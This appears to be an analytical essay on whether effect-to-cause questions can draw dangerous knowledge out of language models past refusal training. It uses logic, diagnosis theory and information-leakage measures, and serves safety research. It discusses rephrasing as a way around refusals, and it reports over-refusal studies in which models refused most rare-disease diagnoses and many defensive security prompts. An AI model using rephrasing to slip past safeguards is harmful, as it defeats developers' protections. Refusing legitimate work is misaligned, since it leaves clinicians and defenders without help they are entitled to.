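# Abductive Reasoning and the Elicitation of Dangerous Knowledge from Language Models

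## Refusals, and questions that run from effect to cause

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Developers train some language models further to make chat models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which hold a conversation and follow instructions. Chat models also decline some instructions, which researchers call refusal. Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests its developer judges harmful.

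Many harmful requests ask how to cause something. People also ask what caused a harm that has already happened, as when a doctor wants to know what made a patient ill or an engineer wants to know why a bridge fell. Answering either kind of question requires knowledge of causes and effects. A model that refuses the first kind may still answer the second, and it is not obvious that it should refuse.

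### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers build these models in stages. In the first, pretraining, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that this gives the model a broad base of information. The model also learns hazardous knowledge at this stage. A model that learns the toxicology a medical student needs also learns much of what a poisoner would want, because much of the text is the same.

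Caution comes later, in post-training. One common step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer supplies prompts together with model replies and adjusts the model until it tends to produce those replies. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the usual objective, which training makes as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

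Here x is the prompt, y the desired reply, and π the probability that the model, with its current settings θ, gives to each fragment of the reply, given the prompt and the earlier fragments. To teach refusal, the developer mixes harmful prompts paired with refusals into a larger pool of ordinary prompts paired with helpful answers. The paper cites a 2023 result by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals in only about 5% of the training pairs were often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts.

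The objective measures only how well replies match prompts and has no term for danger, so the model's behaviour on a prompt unlike any in the training set depends on how it generalises from the examples.

The other common step is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model produces replies, people rate them, and training makes replies like the highly rated ones more likely. If raters prefer refusals over dangerous instructions, the model learns to refuse requests for such instructions more often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the main way of fine-tuning models to be helpful and harmless, and warns that human approval is a flawed measure of good behaviour.

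OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributed poor decision boundaries partly to models having to infer the desired behaviour from large sets of labelled examples, without seeing the rules behind the labels. Its remedy was to train models on the text of the safety policy and have them reason about that text before answering. The policy can be fairly plain. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells them to follow instructions except in specific categories that call for refusal or a restricted answer.

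Training a model on the policy did not make its refusals fully consistent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests put to o3, an OpenAI model that had gone through this training. Both asked for exactly the same technical information, but they differed in how strongly the wording hinted at a harmful purpose. The model answered one in full and refused the other. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the design of refusal training, which treats each prompt as either safe or unsafe and so emphasizes apparent intent. OpenAI has since adopted safe-completion, which scores the safety of the answer instead. This single example shows that wording can matter a great deal when the information stays fixed, but because both requests asked how to do something, it doesn't show whether the direction of a question matters.

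*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, reports an argument by Jain and colleagues that safety fine-tuning often works as a "wrapper" that suppresses existing capabilities without removing them. If so, a model that refuses still has the knowledge, and a question that doesn't trigger the refusal can elicit it. The alternative is to keep the knowledge out from the start, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did by filtering documents related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also describes 6.9-billion-parameter models with safety built in at pretraining that resisted 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on biothreat-related text.

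The wrapper picture probably does not describe every model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to refuse, using three different methods, and found that both the method and the data changed how the model computes a refusal. A result about one model's refusals may therefore not hold for a model trained differently.

### A collapsed loaf, asked about twice

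A forward request asks how to bring about an outcome, as in "How would I make a loaf of bread collapse?", while a backward request describes an outcome and asks what caused it, as in "Why did this loaf collapse?"

Both answers rest on the same baking science. Mixing traps gas cells in the dough, the cells grow as the dough rises, and baking sets this foam into a crumb. *Intrinsic wheat lipid composition effects the interfacial and foaming properties* explains that when dough is too weak, its network holds the gas cells less well. In The Takeout's *Why Your Bread Collapses After Baking*, the sourdough teacher Amy Coyne names three causes of a sunken loaf. The dough may have risen for too long and lost its structure, the middle may not have baked through, or the gluten, the protein network that gives dough its stretch, may not have developed properly. Anyone answering either question needs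 to know these causes and why each leads to collapse.

Beyond this, the answers differ. A person who wants a collapsed loaf needs only one method and can pick the easiest. They then need practical details that a list of causes does not supply, namely how long to leave the dough, how warm the kitchen should be, and how to tell when the dough has gone far enough.

The person with the ruined loaf can't choose among possible causes, because they need to find the one that ruined it. That takes evidence about this loaf, such as whether the middle was wet and how long the dough stood, and some sense of what usually goes wrong. Coyne says overproofing is the most common fault among home bakers, and that she sees underbaking more in quick breads than in yeast doughs. Those facts help a great deal with diagnosis but are almost useless to someone planning a collapse.

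How much the answers overlap also depends on how detailed each one is. "It was overproofed" fully answers the backward question but is a poor set of instructions. A fuller diagnosis might add that the inside of a loaf should reach 190 to 200 degrees Fahrenheit, depending on the bread, which would also belong in a good forward answer. The two questions are therefore distinct but related.

Abduction is inference from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Its conclusions are provisional, since further evidence may favour a different explanation. Forward and backward requests differ in the direction of inference, which runs from causes to effects in the first and from effects to causes in the second. Working backward can be hard. If all three faults would have left the same sunken loaf, no one can tell from the loaf alone which fault occurred, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

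### Dual-use knowledge, and how much help an answer gives

Questions about bread are harmless whether they run from cause to effect or from effect to cause, but questions about dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate and harmful ends, are harder to handle. Virology is the standard example, and computer security is another. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusing by topic is inadequate in security work because the same assistance can support a defender and an attacker. Yuan and colleagues count a prompt as dual-use when it seems legitimate but could be harmful depending on operational detail. On that view, much of the risk lies in how specific the answer is.

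Uplift is how much using a model increases a person's ability to do something. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the UK AI Safety Institute has used the word for help to people with bad intentions, the research organisation RAND for any gain in human performance, and OpenAI for changes from one model version to the next. The same paper criticises the word for presupposing an improvement, when access to a model might leave people no better at a task, or worse.

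A measure of uplift needs a baseline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold, which counts only help beyond "other publicly available research or tools". The threshold relies on controlled trials comparing people who have the model with people who do not. By that standard, an accurate answer on an alarming subject may give no uplift if the asker could have found it in a library the same afternoon, but a lot if the asker would never have known where to look.

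### Why a model cannot simply refuse backward questions

Backward requests might draw out knowledge that forward requests would not, but refusing them too would obstruct a large part of skilled work. Physicians start from symptoms and look for the disease. Accident investigators start from wreckage, forensic scientists from traces, and security teams from a machine that is behaving oddly. Finding the cause matters more when the harm is more serious, so a rule against such questions would do the most damage where an answer is most needed.

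Over-refusal means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) measured an extreme case in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. They gave four models 1,122 lists of symptoms from rare-disease cases and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses. Claude Fable 5, at the time Anthropic's most capable public model, refused 1,115 of them, or 99.4%. Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused none, and put the correct disease first in roughly 21 to 28% of cases. When the researchers repeated the refused cases with a plainer prompt, Fable 5 still refused 1,011. It put the correct disease first in 39% of the 104 it answered, though these were not a representative sample.

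The refusals fell most heavily on inherited metabolic disorders in children, which have very little to do with weapons work. (The paper attributes its breakdown by data source to the first run, but the breakdown adds up to 1,011 refusals out of 1,115, so it seems to describe the second.) It is unclear what caused the refusals. Those in the first run came back with no text, which would fit a separate filter stopping the exchange before the model replied, but Okonkwo and colleagues could not tell from outside whether a filter or the model's own training was responsible. They also asked each question only once. The result is therefore weak evidence about refusal training, but very strong evidence of what happens to diagnosis when a safeguard of any kind is too broad.

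Computer security offers a less extreme case, with requests from people actually at work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts that students wrote while defending live systems in a sanctioned contest. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, counting evasive or deliberately vague replies as refusals. They refused 34.3% of prompts about malware analysis (working out what a piece of hostile software does) and 18.9% of those about incident response. Defenders have to use the attackers' vocabulary, which made the models more likely to refuse them.

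However, the direction of the task does not explain this pattern. The models refused most often, at 43.8%, when students asked for help hardening a system, which is a forward task. They never refused in log analysis, a strongly backward task in which a defender reconstructs what happened from recorded traces.

Better training can reduce how often models refuse legitimate questions. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) compared ordinary virology questions with a standard set of hazardous biology questions. It found that, in the models' representations, 43% of the virology questions fell inside the region that holds 90% of the hazardous ones. Plain refusal training led the models to refuse both kinds alike in this overlap, at rates that reached 100%. Models trained with a modified method still refused up to 100% of the hazardous questions, but their refusals of the nearest virology questions rose only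 to about a third. That is a large improvement, though refusals at that rate would still irritate a virologist using the model.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

A model's refusal of one request and answer to another does not by itself show that the safeguard failed. That conclusion depends on three further questions, each of which has to be answered separately.

- Do explaining an outcome and bringing it about need the same knowledge?
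- Do models refuse forward and backward requests at different rates, when the subject and the level of detail are the same?
- Would the answers to backward requests help anyone do harm that they could not otherwise have done?

The loaf example suggests that the knowledge needed for forward and backward requests overlaps in part. Even if it overlapped completely, a model might refuse both kinds of request equally, in which case the direction of the question would open no gap. If a model refuses every forward request on some subject but answers every backward one, that could be a hole in the safeguard, or it could be good judgement if the diagnoses contain nothing a person could act on. The only way to tell which is to assess whether the diagnoses could help someone cause harm, which a count of refusals doesn't measure.

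Expectations about refusal rates conflict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that users can sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request, but asking from effect to cause is a particular kind of rephrasing and might have different results. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tested 16 combinations of model and supporting software on biology tasks, concludes that refusal depends on the surface language of a request. The systems refused routine research at significant rates and missed many hazards that the wording did not reveal. If this holds generally, models should often answer an effect-to-cause request written in neutral professional language.

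Campbell and colleagues, by contrast, found that flagged words and statements of authorisation together predicted refusals barely better than chance, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.83. If refusals depend on meaning, a backward request may be similar enough to its forward counterpart for the model to refuse both. Neither study varied the direction of a request while holding the rest fixed, so neither can establish whether direction affects refusals.

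Several kinds of evidence bear on refusals of questions that run from effect to cause. Logic can show when an explanation and a plan draw on the same premises, and information theory can measure how much an answer reveals. In behavioural experiments, researchers change the form of a question and count the refusals, while in experiments inside models they look for the internal signals that produce them. Capability tests measure how well models reason from outcomes to causes. Investigators' case reports show what working backward yields in practice, and developers' accounts show which safeguards they rely on after deployment.

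## Logical theory: when explaining an outcome and planning it need the same knowledge

The loaf example suggested that a diagnosis and a plan draw on some of the same knowledge. For simple devices, logicians can say exactly when the overlap is complete, because their definition of an explanation also fits a plan. The questions people ask language models are usually messier, so how far this result applies to them depends largely on which features of the simple cases they lack.

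### From a surprising fact to the best explanation

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the word "abduction" and reduced the inference to three lines:

- Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
- If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
- So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

If C is a sunken loaf and A is the hypothesis that the dough stood too long, the baker has only a reason to suspect A.

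Peirce used abduction to describe how people think of hypotheses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* explains, he left the assessment of hypotheses to deduction, which draws testable predictions from them, and to induction, which reaches a verdict once the predictions have been tested. In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that the inference can't be how anyone first thinks of the hypothesis A, because A already appears in the second line of Peirce's schema. Frankfurt also tried reading the schema as a filter that picks out hypotheses worth testing. But infinitely many hypotheses may account for a given fact, and a filter that accepts all of them is of little use. Igor Douven, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, replies that a hypothesis can entail a fact without explaining it satisfactorily, so far fewer would pass a filter that required a satisfactory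 explanation.

Philosophers now mostly use "abduction" for a bolder inference. In 1965 Gilbert Harman described inference to the best explanation, in which a person accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Under the textbook rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), a person considers the evidence and a set of candidate explanations, then infers that the best candidate is true. Peirce's writings on abduction never mention a best explanation, because he was describing how hypotheses arise rather than which one to believe.

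That rule gives a wrong answer if the true explanation is not on the list, a problem Bas van Fraassen called believing "the best of a bad lot". New information can also overturn its conclusions. A neighbour who sees two estranged friends jogging together may infer that they have made up, then learn that they once ran a business together and still have finances to settle.

Peter Lipton later combined the two ideas into a process of generating a few plausible hypotheses and then choosing among them. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two stages to organise research on language models, where "abduction" had come to mean several different tasks. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) draws a similar line between weak abduction, which produces a hypothesis without much commitment to it, and strong abduction, which infers the best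 one. The distinction matters for misuse because a saboteur needs only one workable method and so can stop at the first stage.

### One definition for explanations and plans

Researchers in artificial intelligence needed a version of abduction that a computer could carry out. Kakas, in *Abduction*, gives the usual logical definition. Let T be a theory, meaning a set of statements about how some part of the world works, and let O be an observation. The task is to find a set of statements E, the explanation, such that

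$$T \cup E \models O \quad \text{and} \quad T \cup E \text{ is consistent.}$$

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so if T and E are true, O must be true. The consistency condition excludes any E that contradicts T, since a contradiction entails everything and would therefore "explain" any outcome.

This definition is too broad because, as Kakas points out, it would let an observation explain itself, or let someone explain it by inventing a new theory unrelated to T. Researchers therefore restrict E to a class of statements chosen beforehand, called abducibles. The general rules stay in T, and E contains particular facts. In the loaf example, T contains the rule that dough collapses if it stands too long, O is the collapse, and E is the fact that this dough stood too long.

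If O is instead a goal and the abducibles are actions someone could take, the two conditions require a set of actions that would achieve the goal and don't conflict with the rest of the theory, which is a fair description of a plan. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Abductive Planning* (2018) makes this substitution explicitly. It treats the initial and goal states together as an observation, looks for a hypothesis that explains how the goal came about, and interprets that hypothesis as a plan. In *Computational Logic and Human Thinking*, Kowalski also uses abduction both to explain observations and to generate plans.

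The link has practical uses. *Diagnosis as Planning Revisited* (Sohrabi, Baier and McIlraith, 2010) established a correspondence between computing diagnoses and generating plans for systems that change in discrete steps, and its first experiments suggested that planning software could produce diagnoses efficiently. Sohrabi and colleagues explain that because actions cause the changes in such systems, a diagnosis often consists of events that would have led to the observed behaviour. More recently, *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) uses a single knowledge base to work out both what someone must assume and what they should do.

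Classical logic makes the shared part easy to see. If E is a finite set of statements, read as one long "and", then

$$T \cup E \models O \quad \text{exactly when} \quad T \models (E \rightarrow O).$$

An explanation and a plan therefore rest on the same conditional, "if E, then O". Someone offering an explanation adds that E probably happened, and someone offering a plan adds that E is feasible. A person who trusts either answer can learn the conditional from it, even if they know nothing about T.

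The formalism also complicates the idea that a plan runs from cause to effect. Carrying out a plan goes in that direction, but a planner may well start with the goal and search backward for actions that lead to it. Whether a request runs from cause to effect or from effect to cause is therefore clearer from its wording than from the work needed to answer it.

### A lamp that fails to light

*Answer Set Planning* (Son, Pontelli and colleagues, 2022) surveys a method in which a programmer writes a planning problem as logical rules and a solver searches for sets of statements that satisfy them all. Each set corresponds to a plan. One chapter applies the method to diagnosis, using a small circuit from *Diagnostic reasoning with A-Prolog* (Balduccini and Gelfond).

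The circuit has two switches, a relay and a bulb. Closing the first switch activates the relay, which closes the second switch, and the bulb lights. The operator's only possible action is to close the first switch. Two outside events can also occur. The bulb can break, or a power surge can damage the relay, along with the bulb if it is unprotected.

Suppose the operator wants light. The solver looks for an action that will light the bulb and finds that closing the first switch is enough. The operator closes the switch, but the bulb stays dark. According to the record, both switches were open at the start, the relay and bulb were sound, and the bulb had protection. Given that record, the bulb should have lit, so something unrecorded must have happened.

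To find out what, the solver uses the same description of the circuit and nearly the same program:

| | Planning | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Period searched | Steps still to come | Steps already past |
| Events the solver may add | The operator's actions | Outside events |
| Condition to satisfy | The bulb is lit | Everything observed, including the dark bulb |
| Result | Close the first switch | The bulb broke, a surge occurred, or both |

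(The diagnostic rule printed in the survey allows exactly one outside event per step, which would exclude the third explanation, but the survey's general definition permits it.)

Son and colleagues define an explanation by consistency, so the added events must fit the record but need not entail that the bulb is dark. In this circuit, all three explanations do entail it, because the starting state is fully known and every event has a definite effect.

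The example is persuasive, but it plans for a lit bulb and diagnoses a dark one. The plan uses the rules for normal operation, while the diagnosis also needs the rules for damage. A proper comparison must use the same outcome for both. Someone might want the bulb to stay dark after the switch closes, and be able to break the bulb or cause a surge. If those events were treated as that person's actions, the solver would return the same three answers as before, now as plans.

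If that person can only close the switch, they have no plan for keeping the bulb dark, although the three explanations are still just as good. If nobody has closed the switch yet, the easiest way to keep the bulb dark is to leave the switch open, but that can't explain why a bulb stayed dark with the switch closed. So even in a circuit with four parts, the explanations and plans match only if the planner starts from the same circumstances and can cause the events that the diagnostician suspects.

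### Diagnosis from a model of normal behaviour

The lamp's three explanations depend on the rules for damage. It is possible to diagnose a device without any such rules. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, showed how to do it from a description of how the device behaves when all its parts work. If an observation contradicts that description, at least one part must be faulty. A diagnosis is a smallest set of parts Δ for which the contradiction goes away once we suppose that the parts in Δ are abnormal and all the others are sound. In symbols, with SD for the system description, OBS for the observations and AB for "abnormal", Δ is a minimal set of components such that

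$$SD \cup OBS \cup \{AB(c) : c \in \Delta\} \cup \{\neg AB(c) : c \notin \Delta\}$$

is consistent.

Reiter's main example is a full adder, a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. Given the inputs 1, 0 and 1, it should produce a sum digit of 0 and a carry digit of 1. A faulty adder produces 1 and 0 instead, so both outputs are wrong. There are three possible diagnoses. In the first, only one gate near the input is faulty, which would make both outputs wrong. In the other two, the gate that produces the sum digit is faulty, along with one of two gates on the path to the carry digit. None of the diagnoses specifies what went wrong inside a gate or how someone could cause the fault.

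If the damage rules were removed from the lamp example, Reiter's method would give two alternative diagnoses, a faulty relay or a faulty bulb, and neither would involve surges. Reiter also includes a medical example, the rule that an adult's heart normally beats between 70 and 90 times a minute. A heart beating 120 times a minute breaks the rule and so counts as abnormal, but the rule contains nothing about what speeds up a heart. Reiter's theory can use a list of known faults where one exists, but it doesn't need one.

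The two kinds of diagnosis also differ in the direction of entailment. Poole observes in *Normality and Faults in Logic-Based Diagnosis* that an abductive diagnosis entails the observations, whereas in the consistency-based approach the observations entail that at least one of the diagnoses holds. An abductive conditional such as "If there was a surge, the bulb is dark" could be a step in a plan. A consistency-based one such as "If the bulb is dark, the relay or the bulb is faulty" helps a repairer decide where to look, but it gives a saboteur little more than the names of two parts, which are also on the wiring diagram.

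Poole illustrates the difference with two batteries in series. A healthy battery gives between 1.2 and 1.6 volts, so a healthy pair should give at least 2.4. If the pair gives 1.456, a model of normal behaviour is enough to show that at least one battery is abnormal. An abductive diagnosis has to explain the reading, so it also needs the voltages that faulty batteries produce. Poole concludes that the two approaches are equally powerful but need different knowledge.

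Theseider Dupré shows in *Abductive and Consistency-Based Diagnosis Revisited* that abductive and consistency-based diagnosis give the same results whenever the model is fully predictive, meaning that every assumption about the parts yields exactly one value for each observable. The lamp model with its damage rules meets this condition, but few models of larger systems do, because most are simplifications that leave some values open.

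### Why questions in statistics

Statisticians draw the same contrast. In *Why ask Why?*, Gelman and Imbens (2013) distinguish forward causal questions, about the effects of causes ("What would happen to sales if we cut the advertising?"), from reverse causal questions, about the causes of effects ("Why did sales drop?").

A forward causal question has a well-defined answer, even if the answer is hard to find. For a treatment T that someone either receives or does not, and a person with background characteristics x, the effect on an outcome y is

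$$y(T=1, x) - y(T=0, x),$$

the outcome with the treatment minus the outcome without it. No such formula exists for a question that begins with "why". Gelman and Imbens ask why members of the US Congress running for re-election raise so much more money than their challengers. Perhaps donors like to back a winner, or know the incumbent's name, or want favours, or the incumbents are simply better candidates. All of these could be true to some extent and could interact, and Gelman and Imbens hold that in general no amount of data would single out one answer as *the* cause.

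On their account, a reverse question is still useful because it shows that something in the world doesn't fit the model people had been using. If a small town has an unexpected number of cancer cases, researchers who ask "why here?" can propose causes and then test each one by estimating its effect. A question about the causes of an effect is thus answered with claims about the effects of causes.

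Their terms don't match forward and backward requests exactly. Gelman and Imbens class "Did overproofing sink this loaf?" as forward inference because it concerns the effect of a defined cause, even though the loaf has already sunk. But someone who requests a way to sink a loaf starts from an effect and asks for a cause. The argument therefore shows that a vague backward request leaves the person answering to decide which kind of cause counts, not that backward requests are unanswerable.

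This partly supports the comparison with planning and partly weakens it. Once someone has turned a "why" question into a testable claim, the claim has the form "changing X changes Y", which is the form planners work with. But many good answers contain nothing that anyone could change. The people in the town with many cancers may be genetically more susceptible, or the count may be high by chance, as it will be in a few towns out of a great many. Astronomy has an even clearer example. In the nineteenth century John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier explained the odd orbit of Uranus by proposing an undiscovered planet, and astronomers soon found Neptune. Their explanation was excellent, but nobody could have used it to change the orbit of Uranus.

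### Testing the equivalence

The argument for equivalence is that the same E satisfies the same definition whether O is observed or wanted. Several objections, some stronger than others, concern how often this holds outside a toy circuit.

Underdetermination is the most familiar of them. Some philosophers argue that when hypotheses make the same predictions, no evidence could favour one over another, so nobody is entitled to believe any particular one. Defenders of inference to the best explanation answer that one hypothesis may still explain the evidence better, for instance by being simpler. Diagnosticians face a milder version, as with the sunken loaf, because more evidence might distinguish the causes. In Poole's battery example, a pair of batteries that gives 1.517 volts might be one healthy battery and one shorted one, or two flat ones. Measuring each battery separately would show which.

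This underdetermination usually doesn't stop someone from getting a plan out of an explanation. Someone who wants a reading of 1.517 volts doesn't care which pair produced the last one, because either will do. An explanation can be wrong about the past and still describe something that would work. Underdetermination does protect a secret when the asker needs the method that was actually used, as when a baker tries to work out a rival's recipe from the taste of the bread but several recipes would taste the same. It also offers some protection when the listed causes merely fit the evidence, since some of them might not produce the outcome at all.

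Underdetermination does affect the order of the list. The best explanation is the likeliest or simplest, while the best plan is the easiest or most reliable, and the two can be entirely different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who comes into the kitchen in the morning and finds crumbs, butter, jam and an empty milk carton on the table. The natural conclusion is that a housemate had a midnight snack. A housemate could also have arranged the things to look that way, but this seems contrived. For someone who wants to create the scene, though, arranging the things on the table is the obvious method.

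The objection from coarse detail is much stronger. The formal definition requires that T and E entail the observation, and hardly any everyday explanation meets that requirement. Theseider Dupré repeats an example from Henry Kautz, who studied how computers might recognise people's plans. A woman's desire for food explains why she is going to a supermarket, but it doesn't entail that she will go to this particular one. Most people would still accept the explanation. They would also accept that a torch is dim because its battery is flat, although "flat" covers a wide range of voltages.

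Adding detail to the explanation, as in "the battery is flat and giving 0.8 volts", can restore the entailment. But the asker already had that number from the voltmeter, and adding it doesn't teach anyone how to make a battery give 0.8 volts.

Some explanations are consistent with an outcome but don't entail it, which makes them useless as plans. Theseider Dupré considers a tank whose pump has weakened, so that less water flows in. A control system responds by letting less water out. If the model records only whether each flow is above or below normal, and not by how much, the pump fault is consistent with every later reading of the water level and entails none of them. A mechanic could still be right to blame the pump, but knowing about the fault would not help someone produce a particular water level.

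Knowing a cause is also different from being able to reproduce it. In the lamp circuit, a surge is a basic event. The description includes its effects, but not where surges come from or what a person would need to make one. The only rule about when an action is possible concerns the switch. Balduccini and Gelfond separate the operator's actions from outside events, which captures the difference quite well, since the diagnosis ends at an event the operator can't perform. To turn the diagnosis into a plan, someone would have to make the surge a goal and add rules for achieving it, and those rules might be far harder to find than the diagnosis. Other causes are trivial to reproduce. For example, anyone who learns that a loaf sank because the dough stood too long can let another dough stand too long.

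This weakens an argument often made for shared models, that one description of a system will serve for planning, diagnosis and repair. A description can contain everything needed for diagnosis but omit most of what planning requires. Theseider Dupré cautions that the right level of simplification may depend on the task. Poole goes further, suggesting there may be no way to write down the facts of a subject independently of how they will be used.

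The last objection is that a person who can describe an outcome well enough to get a useful diagnosis may already know much of the subject, which would reduce the uplift they get from the answer. To recognise the dark bulb as a symptom, the operator had to expect it to light, and the formal record of what came before has six entries. Peirce's "surprising fact" and the misfit that Gelman and Imbens describe both depend on some model of what is normal.

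This is true of some askers, but it is a weak safeguard. The operator knew how the lamp should work but didn't need to know what a surge does to a relay, because the diagnosis supplied that. People can also repeat a description they don't understand. And the definition of abduction doesn't depend on whether O has really happened, so the logic is the same for a real outcome and an imagined one.

### What survives

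Explaining an outcome does not always require the same knowledge as planning it, since Reiter's diagnoses require no knowledge of how anything fails. An explanation can serve as a plan if it is specific enough to entail the outcome, if the asker can produce the events in it by means they already have, and if they can match the surrounding circumstances. If an explanation meets only the first condition, the asker still learns a true conditional about what would bring about the outcome, but has to find the rest elsewhere.

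Logic alone can't show how valuable that conditional is. It may be common knowledge or the one thing the asker lacked, and telling which requires a measure of how much an answer reveals. Logic also can't show how specific explanations tend to be in practice, which requires evidence from real investigations. But it does suggest that a safeguard should take into account the content of the answer as well as the form of the question. If someone asks why a lamp is dark, "the relay has failed" and "a surge burned out the relay" are both good answers, but only the second identifies something that would darken another lamp.

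## Information theory: measuring what an answer gives away

Blaming a surge for the dark lamp gives away more than blaming the relay, but we need a measure to say how much more. Most tests of a model's safeguards record only whether the model produced forbidden kinds of text, so they don't provide one. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed judging an answer by what the asker can infer from it. On their view, an answer may contain nothing forbidden and still let the asker work out what the provider meant to withhold. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) formalises a similar idea for private information that someone might infer from a model's harmless outputs.

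### Confidence before and after

Information leakage is how much an answer raises the asker's confidence in a conclusion that the provider meant to withhold. Glukhov and colleagues define it as

$$\text{leakage} = p_{\text{after}} \, \ln \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

where p is the asker's confidence in the withheld conclusion, from 0 to 1. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

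Suppose a cake has come out badly. The baker knows that the butter was to blame but would rather not say so. A customer considers the butter, eggs, milk and baking powder equally likely causes, and so starts with a confidence of 0.25 that it was the butter. The baker's answer can raise that confidence without mentioning butter. If it rises to 0.60, the leakage is 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.25), or about 0.53 nats. A vaguer answer that raises it to 0.30 leaks about 0.05 nats, roughly a tenth as much.

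| Confidence before | Confidence after | Logarithm of the ratio | Leakage in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |

The last two rows show why the formula multiplies by the final confidence. In both, confidence rises ninefold, so the logarithm alone gives them the same score. But someone at 0.9 is nearly sure of the answer, while someone at 0.009 still thinks it is almost certainly wrong. Multiplying by the final confidence makes the first change score a hundred times higher than the second.

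The weighting doesn't settle every comparison so clearly. A rise from 0.001 to 0.2 leaks 1.06 nats, about twice as much as a rise from 0.6 to 1. Whether a new lead that is probably wrong matters more than a final confirmation depends on how easily the asker can check it. The butter is easy to check because anyone can taste it.

Following one named conclusion does avoid a problem with simpler measures. Suppose another customer is seven-eighths sure that the eggs were bad and divides the rest equally between butter and milk. On learning that the eggs were fine, the customer considers butter and milk equally likely. Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, has risen from 0.67 bits to 1 bit, so by that measure the customer now knows less than before. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) uses the same numbers to show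 how the usual way of scoring a single answer can mislead. The customer's confidence that the butter was bad has risen from 1/16 to 1/2, and the formula above gives a leakage of 1.04 nats.

### Why the direction of the question drops out

The formula depends only on the two confidences, not on the wording of the question, the apparent purpose of the asker or the direction of inference. If answers to "What spoiled this cake?" and "How could I spoil a cake like this?" would both move the same person from 0.25 to 0.60 on the same conclusion, both leak 0.53 nats, even though the first question calls for backward inference and sounds like a diagnosis.

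Direction can still matter when the provider chooses which conclusion to withhold. "Bad butter spoiled this cake" and "bad butter would spoil a cake" are different claims, and an answer can leak a lot about either one while leaking very little about the other. Suppose the baker replies that any of the four ingredients could have spoiled the cake. The customer's confidence that the butter did it stays at 0.25, so the reply leaks nothing about the diagnosis. But if the reply raises the customer's confidence that old baking powder could ruin a cake from 0.5 to 0.95, it leaks 0.61 nats about that claim.

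For preventing misuse, the general claim is usually the one to measure, since it is the conditional that an explanation and a plan share.

### A limit on expected leakage

A provider has to decide how its model will behave before it knows what the model will reply, so Glukhov and colleagues define an expected leakage. They add up the leakage over all the withheld conclusions for each possible reply, then average these totals, weighted by how likely each reply is. A safeguard meets their standard if this average is at most a chosen limit, ε, for every possible question and every asker whose starting beliefs fall within a stated range.

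That would be a far stronger guarantee than a high refusal rate, which covers only the prompts somebody has tried. Under the limit, no rephrasing could yield more than ε on average, including one that turns a forward request into a backward one.

The limit applies to each answer separately, and leakage accumulates. In the 2025 published version of the paper, Glukhov and colleagues prove that k answers leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between the answers. That term is zero if the answers are independent given the asker's conclusion. Even then, with ε at 0.05 nats, ten answers could leak 0.5 nats, nearly as much as the jump from 0.25 to 0.60. A provider would need to set ε based on how many questions a person is likely to ask, which is hard if it can't tell which conversations belong to the same person.

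A low average can also include a few very bad cases. The 2024 version describes a simple way to meet the limit, in which the model gives its real answer only some of the time and otherwise returns an empty reply. If the full answer would take the cake customer from 0.25 to certainty, it leaks ln 4, or 1.39 nats. With a limit of 0.05, the model can then give the full answer to about one customer in 28 (3.6%) and still pass.

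Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, discuss a more extreme example, in which a secret is 80 bits long. One system reveals the whole secret one time in eight and otherwise almost nothing, while another always reveals the first 11 bits. The first system leaks slightly less by mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another on average. Yet an eavesdropper has at least a one-in-eight chance of guessing the whole secret from the first system, and a chance of one in 2⁶⁹ from the second. Expected leakage equals mutual information when every possible conclusion is on the withheld list, so it has the same weakness.

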